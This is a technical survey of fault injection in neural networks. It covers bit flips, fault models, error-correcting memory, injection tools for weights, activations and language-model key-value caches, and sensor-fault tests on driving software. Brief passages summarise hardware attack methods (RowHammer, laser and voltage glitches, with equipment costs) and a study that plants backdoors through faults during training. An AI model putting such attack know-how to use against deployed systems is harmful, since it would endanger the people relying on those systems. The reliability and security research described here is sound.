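# Fault injection in neural networks: corrupting inputs, parameters, and operations or instructions

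## What a fault is and how a neural network runs on hardware

Fault injection means deliberately corrupting data, stored values or execution in a running system to observe the effect. Engineers use it to learn how a system behaves when its hardware goes wrong, without waiting years for faults to occur naturally. *A Survey on Deep Learning Resilience Assessment Methodologies* (Ruospo, Sanchez and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure for a neural network as putting a fault into the system, running the network, and comparing the result with a fault-free run, which many papers call the golden run. The tester decides beforehand where the fault goes (the target, which can be the input data, the parameters, or the operations and instructions) and what it does there (the fault model). For example, a fault model might specify that one random bit of one stored weight flips per run. The fault model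 is an assumption about how physical faults behave, and the value of a study depends on how accurate that assumption is.

Fault injection grew out of reliability testing. In the 1970s engineers shorted connections on circuit boards and watched what the computer did. Later they exposed boards to radiation, and then began changing values from software. Similar faults occur naturally in orbit. *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a beginner's survey of the field, traces the research literature back to a 1975 paper on cosmic rays and satellite electronics, which reported four upsets in 17 years of satellite operation. A second line of work came from cryptography. In 1997 researchers used a theoretical model to show that hardware faults could break an encryption system, and attackers have since used faults to extract secret keys and to get past secure boot, the check that a device makes of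 its own software at start-up. Reliability engineers want to know how often an accidental fault does harm, while attackers look for the single fault that does the most. Studies of neural networks have inherited both aims, and interpreting a result depends on knowing which aim the study had.

### One layer, then one inference

A neural network is a chain of layers, and most of the work in a layer follows one formula:

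y = f(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of numbers that arrives at the layer, W is a table of weights, b is a list of biases, and f is a simple non-linear function. The weights and biases together are called the parameters. They are set during training and then stay unchanged in memory. The results y are the activations, which the machine computes anew for every input. Running a trained network on an input is called inference. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (Sze, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the same formula for a single neuron, as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias, passed through f.

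For example, a neuron might have inputs 1, 2 and 0.5, weights 0.5, −0.25 and 1, and a bias of 0.1. The sum is 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative sums with 0 and leaves other sums unchanged. With ReLU, the neuron's activation is 0.6.

The arithmetic is simple, and much of the work is moving numbers to the units that perform it. *Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes the usual levels of memory. Registers lie next to the arithmetic units and deliver a value in a single clock cycle, but typically hold only about a kilobyte. The next level is cache, built from fast on-chip memory (SRAM). After that is main memory, built from cheaper, separate chips (DRAM) that take orders of magnitude more time and energy per access. Large networks fit only in main memory.

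How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* follows the route through a TPU, Google's chip for multiplying matrices. With the input and output ends added, one inference goes roughly like this:

1. A camera, a microphone or a file supplies the input to the host computer, which copies it into the accelerator's main memory.
2. The chip copies a block of weights and a block of activations from main memory into a small on-chip memory.
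3. The blocks move on to the matrix unit, which multiplies 8 × 128 activations by 128 × 128 weights and adds up the products.
4. The results travel back to main memory, block by block, and become the x of the next layer.
5. After the last layer of an image classifier there is one score per class, and the highest score is the answer.

A small control core fetches the instructions that drive the transfers and the arithmetic.

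How far a corrupted value spreads depends on where along this route it sits. A bad pixel affects one inference, while a bad weight in main memory enters every inference until something overwrites it. How To Scale Your Model calculates that a language model with 200 billion parameters, at 16 bits each and spread over 32 chips, needs about 10 milliseconds to read its weights, and it has to read them all for each step of text it produces. One wrong weight can therefore enter the computation up to a hundred times a second. If only the on-chip copy of a weight is wrong, the error ends when the chip discards that copy, although the chip may first have used it on several blocks of activations. A single fault in an arithmetic circuit can also produce many wrong activations because, as Ruospo and colleagues point out, one processing element does the sums for many neurons.

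### Where faults come from

The classic cause of a bit flip, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse, is a particle strike. Neutrons from cosmic rays, or alpha particles from the chip's own packaging, release charge in the silicon, and this charge can flip a bit without damaging the chip. The neutron flux at an airliner's cruising altitude is about 300 times that at sea level.

Low voltage and ageing cause faults by slowing circuits down. A circuit has to finish its work before the next clock tick, and transistors switch more slowly when the supply voltage drops or wear has changed their properties. If a result arrives late, the circuit stores a wrong bit. *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (2026) describes how voltage stress shifts the voltage at which a transistor switches, causing timing errors that reduce the network's accuracy. Designers can rule out such errors by adding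 enough voltage margin, but this uses much more power. Some faults therefore result from a design choice, because trimming the margin to save power raises the bit error rate.

Some chips are defective from the start but pass the factory tests. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026), a study of defective servers at Google, puts the share of devices that silently miscompute because of such defects at roughly one in a thousand. Meta (2025), in an account of its AI hardware reliability, gives the same figure and compares it with one fault per million devices for bit flips of the kind caused by particle strikes. Meta gives no time span or count behind either number, so neither can be used as a failure rate in a calculation. The gap is still wide enough that a wrong result with no error message in a data centre is more likely to come from a defective chip than from a cosmic ray. Meta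 adds that these errors depend on voltage, frequency and temperature, and that a device may start to fail its checks only after months of use. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of language model training, also names latent defects, ageing and aggressive voltage and frequency settings as causes.

People also cause faults on purpose. Liu and colleagues list the main techniques with rough equipment prices:

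- Voltage and clock glitches push the supply voltage or the clock signal briefly out of range and so provoke the same kind of timing error as a worn chip. They cost about $50 to $600 and tend to disturb the whole chip.
- Electromagnetic pulses from a small coil disturb one region of the chip, for $4,000 to over $10,000.
- Lasers can flip individual bits, but the attacker must first open the chip's package. Prices run from $500 to over $50,000.
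- RowHammer needs no equipment. A program reads the same row of DRAM again and again, in one experiment as few as 139,000 times, until cells in the neighbouring rows lose their charge.

The last of these deserves the most attention from anyone whose network runs on a shared server, because the attacker doesn't need physical access to the machine. The difficulty is getting the data worth corrupting into memory cells that happen to be vulnerable.

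### Transient or persistent, random or chosen

Papers on hardware usually call a fault permanent if the circuit has a physical flaw and transient if it doesn't. Someone responsible for a running network needs to know how long the wrong value stays in use. By this measure, a transient fault affects one use of a value or circuit, such as a single multiplication, while a persistent fault lasts until something rewrites the value or someone replaces the part. The difference matters when a cosmic ray flips a bit in a stored weight. A circuit engineer will call this fault transient because the chip is undamaged, but it is persistent for the network, which computes with the wrong weight until somebody reloads the model.

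In their survey, Ruospo and colleagues describe the two fault models that most studies use. A bit flip changes a stored bit until a new value overwrites it. A stuck-at fault fixes an element at 0 or 1, so every read returns that value regardless of what was last written. Ruospo and colleagues acknowledge that these simplified models do not cover newer kinds of fault, such as delays and bridges between wires, but argue that they are good enough for investigating fault tolerance at the application level.

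Real defects are also less regular than a stuck bit. Vavelidou and colleagues tested more than 3,000 servers that Google suspected or had confirmed to be defective, and found errors on 100 of them. Among the servers they analysed, only one produced its error in a test of a single instruction. The others needed a longer sequence, in some cases a full program. The same instruction with the same inputs sometimes gave the right answer and sometimes a wrong one. A simulation of a small processor shows how this can happen. The researchers forced the control bit that signals a ready operand to stay at 1. The first of two identical multiplications then started too early and read a zero. The second was correct because the real value had arrived by then. A permanent fault in the circuit can therefore cause intermittent errors, which a fault model that always repeats the same wrong value will miss.

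Faults also differ in whether their location is random or chosen. Particles and defects hit bits regardless of what those bits do, so a tester imitating them draws locations at random, repeats the run many times and reports the share of runs that went wrong. An attacker, or a tester imitating one, looks for the bit that does the most damage when corrupted. This distinction is independent of duration. A chosen fault can be persistent, such as a RowHammer flip in a selected weight, or transient, such as a clock glitch aimed at one instruction. A low failure rate under random faults gives no assurance against chosen ones, because an attacker may start with a bit that a random draw would hit once in a billion runs.

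### What one flipped bit does to a number

The damage from a bit flip depends on which bit it is and on how the machine encodes numbers. The 32-bit floating-point format works like scientific notation in base 2. One bit holds the sign, eight bits hold the exponent (bits 23 to 30, counting from 0 at the right), and 23 bits hold the fraction. For ordinary numbers the value is

± 2^(E − 127) × (1 + fraction)

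where E is the exponent field read as a whole number. The number 0.5 has E = 126 and a fraction of 0. Flipping single bits in it gives very different results:

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit (0) | 0.50000006 |
| Highest fraction bit (22) | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit (23) | 1.0 |
| Second-highest exponent bit (29) | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit (30) | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
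| Sign bit (31) | −0.5 |

Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 changes its exponent field from 126 (01111110 in binary) to 254 (11111110), so the value becomes 2^(254 − 127), or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The same flip turns 1.0 into infinity. It turns 2.0 into 0, because the exponent field changes from 10000000 to all zeros. Any number with a magnitude below 2 has a 0 in the top exponent bit, and most trained weights are well below 2, so this flip nearly always makes a weight enormous.

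Even then, the effect on the network varies. If the weight of 0.5 in the earlier neuron with activation 0.6 becomes 1.7 × 10³⁸, the sum becomes huge too, and ReLU passes it on unchanged to the next layer. If the same bit flips in the weight −0.25, the sum becomes hugely negative and ReLU cuts it to 0. The neuron then outputs 0 instead of 0.6, a modest error. If the input multiplied by the corrupted weight is 0, the output does not change.

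Some smaller formats limit the jump. The 16-bit format FP16 has five exponent bits, and flipping the top one turns 0.5 into 32,768. BF16, another 16-bit format, keeps all eight exponent bits of the 32-bit format, so the same flip can still produce a value around 10³⁸. In int8, a format common in networks compressed for small devices, each value is a whole number from −128 to 127, and a scale factor converts it to the real weight. Flipping the top bit changes the value by 128, which turns 5 into −123. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.05 becomes −1.23. That may still be a serious error, but the int8 value cannot become infinite. The scale factor is usually a floating-point number, and a flip there alters every weight that shares it. Flipping one bit of an integer changes it by a power of two, which can make the error recognisable. Liu and colleagues mention an election in which the voting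 system counted 4,096 extra votes, or 2¹², the value of one bit in a counter, and they attribute the error to a cosmic ray.

A single flipped bit is a reasonable model of what happens when a particle hits a memory cell. It is a poor model of defective logic, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The group, most of them at Nvidia, simulated a data-centre graphics processor down to its logic gates, forced single points in it to 0 or 1, and ran 63 small test programs, which took over three million simulator hours in total. About half of the corrupted output values (50.68%) became zero, and another 1.01% became infinities or "not a number" codes, which software can easily screen for. Among the remaining corrupted values, less than 40% were single-bit flips, and the exponent bits changed least often. The study covers only permanent faults in one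 chip design, and its test programs performed only arithmetic operations, without running a neural network. The results still give reason to doubt that flipping one uniformly chosen bit reproduces the effect of a bad processor.

### Masked faults, silent corruption and detected errors

After each run the tester sorts the outcome into one of three classes. A masked fault leaves the output unchanged. Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong output with no error signal. A detected unrecoverable error (DUE) ends in a crash or a reported error. Tung and colleagues use a scheme from the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware, that adds a class for faults the hardware repairs immediately, which look masked from the outside. Some runs never finish. In the Nvidia-led simulations, a run counted as hung once it took more than twice the fault-free time. The simulations produced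 about 28,000 DUEs or hangs and 25,000 SDCs, so close to half of the faults with a visible effect gave no warning.

A hardware fault can corrupt a neural network's answers without any other sign of failure. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) describes a test in which a programmable chip was exposed to a proton beam while it classified a series of 100 images. The first 61 answers matched the fault-free reference. The remaining 39 were all "bird", although none of the images showed a bird. The program kept running, each answer arrived after the usual 23 to 24 milliseconds, and the system log recorded nothing, so a monitor that relied on those signals would have missed the error. The error also outlasted its trigger, because something changed between images 61 and 62 in a part of the accelerator's state that it did not refresh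 from one image to the next.

The class of a fault depends on what the tester counts as the output, so an SDC rate means little unless the output is defined. Tung and colleagues compare the contents of memory bit by bit and count any difference as an SDC. Someone testing an image classifier may compare only the winning class. If a fault lowers the winning score from 7.1 to 6.8 while the runner-up stays at 3.0, the fault is an SDC under the first method and masked under the second.

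The fault-free run can also be wrong. If the network labels a cat as a dog both with and without the fault, the fault counts as masked. Some studies therefore report the change in accuracy over a whole test set. Ruospo and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose accuracy drops from 90% to 88% and ask whether that is acceptable, which depends on what the classifier is used for.

### What error-correcting memory repairs

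The standard defence of stored data is an error-correcting code (ECC), which adds check bits to each word of memory. Each check bit records whether a certain group of bits contains an even or an odd number of ones, and each position in the word belongs to a different combination of groups. A small textbook code has seven positions, with four data bits and three check bits. Its groups are numbered 1, 2 and 4, and each position's number is the sum of the groups it belongs to. When the memory controller reads the word, it checks each group again. If groups 2 and 4 fail the check and group 1 passes, the flipped bit is in position 2 + 4 = 6, and the controller flips it back. Server memory typically uses 8 check bits for 64 data bits, which can correct any single flipped bit in the word and detect any two. When it detects two, the machine reports an error and the outcome is usually a DUE. Three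 or more flips in one word can go undetected or cause the controller to flip a correct bit. A 64-bit word holds two weights in 32-bit floating point or eight in int8, and if only one bit in the word has flipped, the controller corrects it before the network uses those weights.

ECC protects a value only from when the machine writes it until it reads it back. If a sensor delivers a bad image, a weight file was already corrupt on disk, or a multiplier returns a wrong product, the memory stores the wrong value with valid check bits. Coverage also differs between machines. Many personal computers lack full ECC on their main memory, and the codes built into newer memory chips repair errors without reporting them and do not protect the link between chip and processor. The processor that Tung and colleagues simulated had ECC on its caches and memory, but the 25,000 silent corruptions still occurred.

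## Choosing between inputs, parameters and operations

The choice of fault injection target depends on which kind of fault is being studied. Corrupting the input data shows how the network handles bad data from a camera, cable or file when the computer is working correctly. Corrupting the parameters shows how a damaged copy of the model affects successive requests until someone reloads it. Corrupting operations or instructions shows what happens when the processor malfunctions but the input data and stored model are intact.

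*Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, by Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues, counts the corruption of individual parameter bits among the most studied fault models of the last decade. But popularity is a poor reason to choose parameters for a particular system, because the risk depends on its memory. One flipped bit in a weight poses little risk on a server whose memory corrects single-bit errors. The risk is greater on graphics cards without error-correcting code (ECC), and cards with GDDR memory commonly leave ECC off by default, according to *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026).

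The physical cause of a fault doesn't determine which target to corrupt. *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks Really* explains that a voltage spike can upset the circuits that calculate or the circuits that control the program. A spike during a memory read can also make the read return wrong data, and if that data is a weight, the tester should model a parameter fault. It therefore helps to start from the component in doubt and list the values and instructions that pass through it.

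### Earlier ways of dividing up the network

In *DeepLaser*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018) compared the layers of a network as targets for an attacker. They set the input layer aside because a fault there has the same effect as changing the input data, which is normally easier. In a hidden layer, the attacker can cause a wrong answer but usually can't predict which one, because they don't know the network's structure. The output layer gives the attacker more control. For example, flipping one particular exponent bit changes a score of 2.43 to 622.08, so the network almost certainly chooses that class.

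In *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) consider the same three places as *DeepLaser* but disagree with it about the input. A small device with a built-in camera doesn't accept uploaded images, so an attacker may need a fault to change the picture. Research on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to mislead a network) suggests that changing a few well-chosen bits can be enough. Dumont and colleagues consider the other two places harder to attack. Attacking a hidden layer takes many faults because a trained network tolerates small disturbances, and the final layer is difficult to hit because the time the device takes to reach it varies. Both views can be right, since *DeepLaser*'s argument applies to a service that accepts uploads, while Dumont and colleagues' argument applies to a sealed device.

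Classifying faults by layer leaves out too much for planning a test. It groups a flipped weight with a skipped instruction if both occur in the same hidden layer, even though only the wrong weight persists into later runs.

*SNIFF* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2020) lists six points where a fault can enter a single neuron: the input, the weight, the product of the two, the bias, the sum and the activation function (the f in the layer formula). The attack aims to steal a model's secret parameters by flipping signs and observing how the output changes, so the attacker has to know exactly which neuron a fault will disturb. The paper adds that a bias fault can change the sum slightly, while a fault in the sum itself can change it greatly. However, the size of the change depends on which bit flips, because flipping the top exponent bit makes a small bias enormous, just as it does a small weight.

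*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (Khalid, Hanif and Shafique, 2021) defines a fault-injection attack as one that corrupts a network's parameters, the data path (the circuits that process numbers) or the control path (the circuits that direct the program). It treats altered inputs and altered training data separately, as adversarial attacks. This division suits a study of attackers, because changing a picture takes different skills from glitching a chip, but it leaves a gap in a reliability study, since bit errors can occur as easily in memory that holds an image as in memory that holds a weight. *Pros and Cons of Fault Injection Approaches for the Reliability Assessment* (Ruospo, Matana Luza and colleagues, 2021) lists input images alongside neurons and weights as places for errors, and cites a study of a car's object detector that flipped single bits in both images and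 weights.

The schemes fit the three targets like this:

| Scheme | Input data | Parameters | Operations and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepLaser*, by layer | Input layer | Hidden or output layer | Hidden or output layer |
| *SNIFF*, by point in a neuron | Input, in the first layer only | Weight, bias | Product, sum, activation function |
| Khalid and colleagues, by hardware | Outside fault injection | Parameters | Data path or control path |

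### Two neurons and four faults

A very small network is enough to show how the targets differ. Take a layer of two ReLU neurons that receive the same two inputs. Neuron A has weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.25. Neuron B has weights 0.25 and 0.75 and a bias of −0.5. For the input (2, 1) the layer computes

A = ReLU(0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 + 0.25) = 0.25

B = ReLU(0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 − 0.5) = 0.75

Now put in one fault at a time:

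- The input 2 becomes 4. A rises to 1.25 and so does B.
- A's first weight becomes 1 instead of 0.5. A rises to 1.25 and B stays at 0.75.
- A's bias becomes 0.125 instead of 0.25. A drops to 0.125 and B stays at 0.75.
- The processor skips an instruction in the ReLU code for A, and the program runs on into the line that writes 0, as Breier and colleagues achieved with a laser on a real microcontroller. A becomes 0 and B stays at 0.75.

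In 32-bit floating point, each of the three changed numbers differs from its original value only in the lowest exponent bit. The results differ only because of which number contained the flipped bit.

We can see how long each fault lasts by having the layer process (0, 1) next and then (2, 1) again, without reloading anything. The table gives A and B for each step.

| Fault, placed during the first inference | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) again |
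|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25, 0.75 | 0, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| Input 2 → 4 | 1.25, 1.25 | 0, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| Weight 0.5 → 1 | 1.25, 0.75 | 0, 0.25 | 1.25, 0.75 |
| Bias 0.25 → 0.125 | 0.125, 0.75 | 0, 0.25 | 0.125, 0.75 |
| Skipped ReLU instruction | 0, 0.75 | 0, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.75 |

The middle column, for the input (0, 1), is identical in every row. The input fault and the skipped instruction are over by then. The wrong weight and the wrong bias are still in memory, but this input masks them. The weight has no effect because it is multiplied by 0. The bias changes A's sum from −0.75 to −0.875, but ReLU turns both values into 0. Both errors reappear when the input is (2, 1) again.

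A tester who had tried only the input (0, 1) would have recorded both parameter faults as harmless. The skipped instruction would also have looked harmless, because A outputs 0 on that input even without the fault. For a persistent fault, it is therefore worth running many inputs through the same corrupted network. A transient fault affects only one run, so the tester has to inject it again for each new input.

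### How far a fault reaches

Within the example's single layer, the input fault reaches both neurons and each of the other three faults reaches one. The next layer takes A's output as input, so an error that began in one neuron can disturb every neuron in later layers.

Breier and colleagues point out in *SNIFF* that an input fault can also stay in one neuron, if it hits only the copy that the neuron is about to multiply and not the value that the whole layer shares. If only A's copy of the 2 becomes a 4, the outputs are 1.25 and 0.75, the same as with the weight fault. A wrong product, 2 instead of 1, also gives these outputs. *SNIFF* uses this equivalence. Its attack needs a product with the wrong sign, which a sign flip in the input, the weight or the product can supply, and its simulation flips the weight. The three faults are interchangeable for a single inference but not over several,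 because only the weight can stay wrong in memory.

The counts also assume that every neuron receives every input. Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers, which slide a small table of weights (a filter) across the picture, so one weight can affect more outputs than one pixel does. With a 3 × 3 filter on a 32 × 32 image, one weight contributes to about a thousand outputs, while one pixel contributes to at most nine of that filter's outputs. Weight faults therefore stay local in some layers but spread widely in others.

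### How long a fault lasts

Usually only parameter faults persist from one inference to the next, but all three targets have exceptions. A dead pixel in a camera corrupts every image. A defective multiplier gives wrong results whenever the program uses it under conditions that trigger the defect, and reloading the model doesn't fix it.

A parameter can also be wrong for only a single use. Dumont and colleagues aimed a laser at the Flash memory of a 32-bit microcontroller, the permanent memory where such a chip keeps a network's weights. During a read, the laser changed a chosen 0 to a 1 in the word being sent to the processor but left the stored word intact. If A's weight had this kind of fault, the table above would show an error in the first column and none in the last. Researchers studying parameter faults should state whether the faults they simulate affect a single read or persist, because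 the damage from a lasting fault grows with every request.

### Activations

An activation is the output of one layer and the input of the next, so it could be classed with either the inputs or the operations. It makes more sense to class it with the operations, because input data come from outside the network, while a wrong activation means that something failed during the computation. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) follows this convention for language models, using a bit flip in an activation to represent a computation fault and a bit flip in a stored weight to represent a memory fault.

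A corrupted activation can come from a faulty calculation or from a fault in memory. On a typical microcontroller, activations sit in SRAM until the next layer reads them, and a particle can flip a bit there even if the calculation was correct. The same wrong value affects the next layer in the same way whatever its cause. Injecting faults into activations therefore covers both cases, but the results don't show whether the memory or the multiplier needs protection.

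### The key-value cache of a language model

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To avoid reprocessing the whole text at every step, it stores two lists of numbers, the key and the value, for each earlier token in each layer. These lists make up the key-value cache. They are activations, since the model computes them from one particular text. But the model uses them again for every further token, so they persist more like parameters do. Because the cache doesn't fit either heading well, it is best tested separately.

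The cache can also make a brief error last. If a multiplier produces a wrong number while the model is reading the prompt, the error can end up in a cached key or value and affect the rest of the answer. Each generation step also adds its own key and value to the cache, so a fault can leave the current token unchanged and still influence later ones. Huang and colleagues therefore seem too optimistic when they argue that, except while the model is reading the prompt, a computation fault has no further effect as long as the current token is correct. If the token is wrong, the model takes it as input for the next step, and the operation fault becomes an input fault.

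The main experiments in one study corrupted only weights and activations, so they missed bit flips in the memory that holds the cache. The researchers therefore extended their tool to flip bits there directly. Readers of a language-model study that reports "memory faults" should check whether that memory included the cache.

The serving software vLLM computes once the keys and values for a shared opening, such as the operator's standing instructions, and caches them for every request that begins the same way. A bit flip in that cache entry can alter only those requests. When Yamamoto and Matsuura tested this, requests with a different opening stayed unchanged in all 120 trials. The fault lasts until vLLM discards the entry, and vLLM keeps frequently used entries indefinitely. A corrupted weight, in contrast, can affect every request. The two faults also need separate repairs, since a bad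 entry has to be cleared from the cache and a bad weight has to be reloaded.

### Program code in memory

A corrupted instruction in memory, like a corrupted weight, stays wrong until something rewrites it. It still belongs with the operations, because the fault changes what the machine does with the numbers rather than the numbers themselves. On the microcontroller that Dumont and colleagues tested, the same laser technique can inject faults into both the weights and the codes that tell the processor which instruction to carry out.

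A flipped bit that disables an instruction in memory differs from a skipped instruction mainly in how many executions it affects. In the program that Breier and colleagues attacked, one loop ran the activation function for all 12 hidden neurons. A single skip affects one pass through the loop, and therefore one neuron, while the flipped bit corrupts every pass. In the two-neuron example, the flipped bit would make the outputs for (2, 1) 0 and 0 on every inference.

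In a programmable chip (FPGA), the bits in configuration memory determine how the circuit is wired. A flipped bit there can alter an arithmetic unit until the configuration is reloaded.

### Training data

Training data are also inputs, but faults in them corrupt the weights the network learns. The saved model contains those weights, so reloading it restores the same error. A fault-free run for comparison requires training a second network on clean data. Deliberately corrupting training data is called data poisoning, which Khalid and colleagues class with adversarial attacks.

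Most fault-injection studies deal with a network that has finished training. *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks for Security-Critical Applications* (2019), for example, explicitly assumes a fault-free learning phase and allows one corrupted weight or bias per run during classification. *FooBaR* (2021) instead describes faults during training that plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that an attacker can use later, without needing to alter the training data. Because the injection site determines the category, *FooBaR* is an operation-fault study, even though the lasting damage is in the parameters. Poisoned data fall outside the three targets unless the study covers training.

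### Matching the tool to the target

The tool has to suit the level of testing as well as the part of the network being corrupted. In their survey, Ruospo and colleagues distinguish between testing the network as software, regardless of the device that will run it, and testing it together with its hardware. Someone still choosing between two models can test at the software level, but someone about to install a model in a particular machine needs to include the hardware.

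Input faults need little equipment, since a few lines of code can alter an image before the network receives it. For parameters and activations there are tensor-level tools, which change numbers inside a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow:

- LLMFI, from Huang and colleagues, attaches a small function to a layer of a language model. Running it just before the layer corrupts a weight, and running it just after corrupts an activation. It adds about 10 to 15% to the running time.
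- LLMEI, from *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026), marks the bits to flip in a map the size of the target. The user sets either an error rate or a fixed number of flips for the parameters and the activations separately.
- InjectTF, from *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow* (2020), makes a copy of a TensorFlow network in which chosen operations return a corrupted result. One value becomes zero, becomes a random number or has one bit flipped.
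- Ares, one of the frameworks in the 2021 overview by Ruospo and colleagues, flips bits in weights, activations and the hidden states that some networks carry from one step to the next.

Tensor-level tools can't corrupt values stored outside tensors, such as loop counters and memory addresses, where a flipped bit may crash the run. NVBitFI works at the instruction level on Nvidia graphics processors, where it flips bits in registers while the program runs. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) extends it for language models, with several faults per run and a choice of instruction type or bit position. Instruction-level injection can affect any of the three targets, because a register can hold an input, a weight, a product or an address. The tester should record which one was corrupted, or the results will combine several kinds of fault in one rate.

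For FPGAs, FireNN flips bits in the parts of the configuration memory that belong to the network.

| Target | Real-world cause | Persistence | Reach | Suitable tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | Bad sensor, damaged file, flip in an image buffer | One inference; longer if the sensor or file is bad | All neurons of a fully connected first layer; a small patch in a convolutional one | A few lines of code before the network |
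| Parameters | Flip in memory, RowHammer, damaged model file | Until somebody reloads a good copy; one use for a read fault | One neuron in a fully connected layer, a whole output map in a convolutional one; open to every request | LLMFI, LLMEI, Ares |
| Activations | Arithmetic error, flip in working memory | One inference; longer through the key-value cache | One value, then potentially the whole next layer | InjectTF, LLMFI, LLMEI, Ares |
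| Key-value cache | Flip in the memory of the graphics processor | Until the software discards the entry | Later tokens, and all requests that share the entry | LLMFI with its cache extension, or a modified vLLM as in Yamamoto and Matsuura |
| Instructions during execution | Voltage or clock glitch, laser, worn or defective circuit | One execution; recurring if the circuit is defective | From one neuron to a crash of the program | NVBitFI |
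| Program code or chip configuration | Flip in the memory that holds it | Until somebody reloads it | Everything that uses the instruction or circuit | An altered copy of the program; FireNN for FPGAs |

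## Injecting faults into input data

An input passes through several pieces of hardware and software before reaching the network's first layer, and any of them can corrupt it. With a camera, the sensor chip turns light into numbers. A link, often the Mobile Industry Processor Interface (MIPI), a standard connection for image sensors, carries the numbers to the computer. Preprocessing software then filters out noise, adjusts brightness and colour, and crops or scales the picture to the size the network requires. A memory buffer holds the result until the network reads it.

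| Place | Typical faults | How a tester imitates them |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Noise, dead pixels, dirt on the lens (occlusion), a camera knocked out of alignment | Add noise, paint dark blobs on the image, change the camera's recorded position or angle |
| Link | Lost, late or altered frames | Drop, delay or overwrite frames |
| Preprocessing | Wrong brightness, contrast, scale or crop | Change these settings for chosen frames |
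| Input buffer | Flipped bits | Flip bits in the stored image |

Flipping bits in image files is a much milder test than flipping them in the buffer that holds the preprocessed input. A camera typically delivers each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Flipping the top bit of a pixel with the value 100 gives 228, which is a bright dot. Preprocessing commonly divides the value by 255 and stores the result, 0.392, in 32-bit floating point. Flipping the top exponent bit of that number gives about 1.3 × 10³⁸, which the first layer then multiplies by its weights.

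Preprocessing can also enlarge a small sensor fault. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) describes an insect on a car's rear camera. The software that built a surround view from the camera images made the insect look like a giant fly blocking the scene.

### Severity and the fault-free run

Each type of fault needs its own measure of severity, such as the share of frames dropped, the delay in seconds or the number of bits flipped. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh, 2018) sets rain on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 means 10,000 streaks per image. It simulates mud or snow on the lens with dark blobs 5 to 50 pixels in radius, and a faulty steering sensor with errors of up to 45 degrees in either direction.

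The severity scales for different input faults have no common unit. If rain causes more failures than fog, the tester may have chosen heavy rain and light fog. It is safer to test each fault at several levels and report where the system starts to fail. The operator can then check how often the real sensor reaches that level.

Testers can easily compare an image classifier's outputs with and without a fault, because they can use the same image in both runs. The comparison is harder for a simulated car, because its steering affects what the camera sees next. Once the steering differs between the two runs, the camera images differ too, and a frame-by-frame comparison no longer isolates the fault's effect. Software timing can also make two fault-free runs differ.

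Testers therefore compare safety outcomes over many runs. How many runs they need is a statistical question that arises for all three targets. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) drove each scenario 50 times without faults. They recorded how close the car came to the nearest obstacle in its path and how far it strayed from the centre of its lane. They could then judge whether a run with a fault was unusual by comparing it with the range of these fault-free results.

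### Corrupting a car's sensors

The same group built AVFI, a fault injector for CARLA, an open-source city driving simulator (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, *AVFI*, 2018). A neural network drives the simulated car using images from one forward-facing camera. AVFI alters each image before it reaches the network, so the network needs no modification. The tool can also corrupt hardware values, add noise to the network's weights, and delay or drop messages.

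AVFI measures the share of trips the car completes in time, the traffic violations and accidents per kilometre, and the time between a fault and the first violation. This last measure shows how long the system has to notice the fault and recover. In the preliminary tests, sensor faults lowered the share of completed trips and made the results more variable.

Delaying the car's response to the network's decision also significantly increased the number of violations. The longest delay Jha and colleagues tested was 30 frames, or 2 s, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres. This fault came after the network, so it was not an input fault, but an equally late camera image would delay the car's reaction in much the same way.

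Rubaiyat and colleagues tested openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that people have used on real roads. The software relies mainly on radar to keep the car's distance from the vehicle ahead, and on a camera to keep the car in its lane. In each simulated run, the car started at 60 mph behind another vehicle, which drove slowly, changed speed or stopped. The researchers corrupted camera images, radar readings, and the car's own speed and steering-angle readings.

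In 5,640 runs, the fault was set to start only in a dangerous situation, such as when the car was gaining on a vehicle less than two or three seconds ahead. In another 5,640 runs, it started at a random time. A hazard meant that the car came too close to the vehicle ahead, stopped for no reason or left its lane. The table gives the share of faults that led to a hazard, excluding runs in which the fault never started because the dangerous situation never arose.

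| Corrupted input | Started in a dangerous situation | Started at a random time |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: rain | 92.9% | 67.5% |
| Camera: changed contrast | 56.1% | 43.5% |
| Camera: blobs on the lens | 51.4% | 37.0% |
| Camera: snow | 40.7% | 28.0% |
| Camera: fog, brightness or blur | 0% | about 0.5% |
| Radar: random errors | 35.6% | 54.2% |
| Radar: ghost vehicle | 21.9% | 14.2% |
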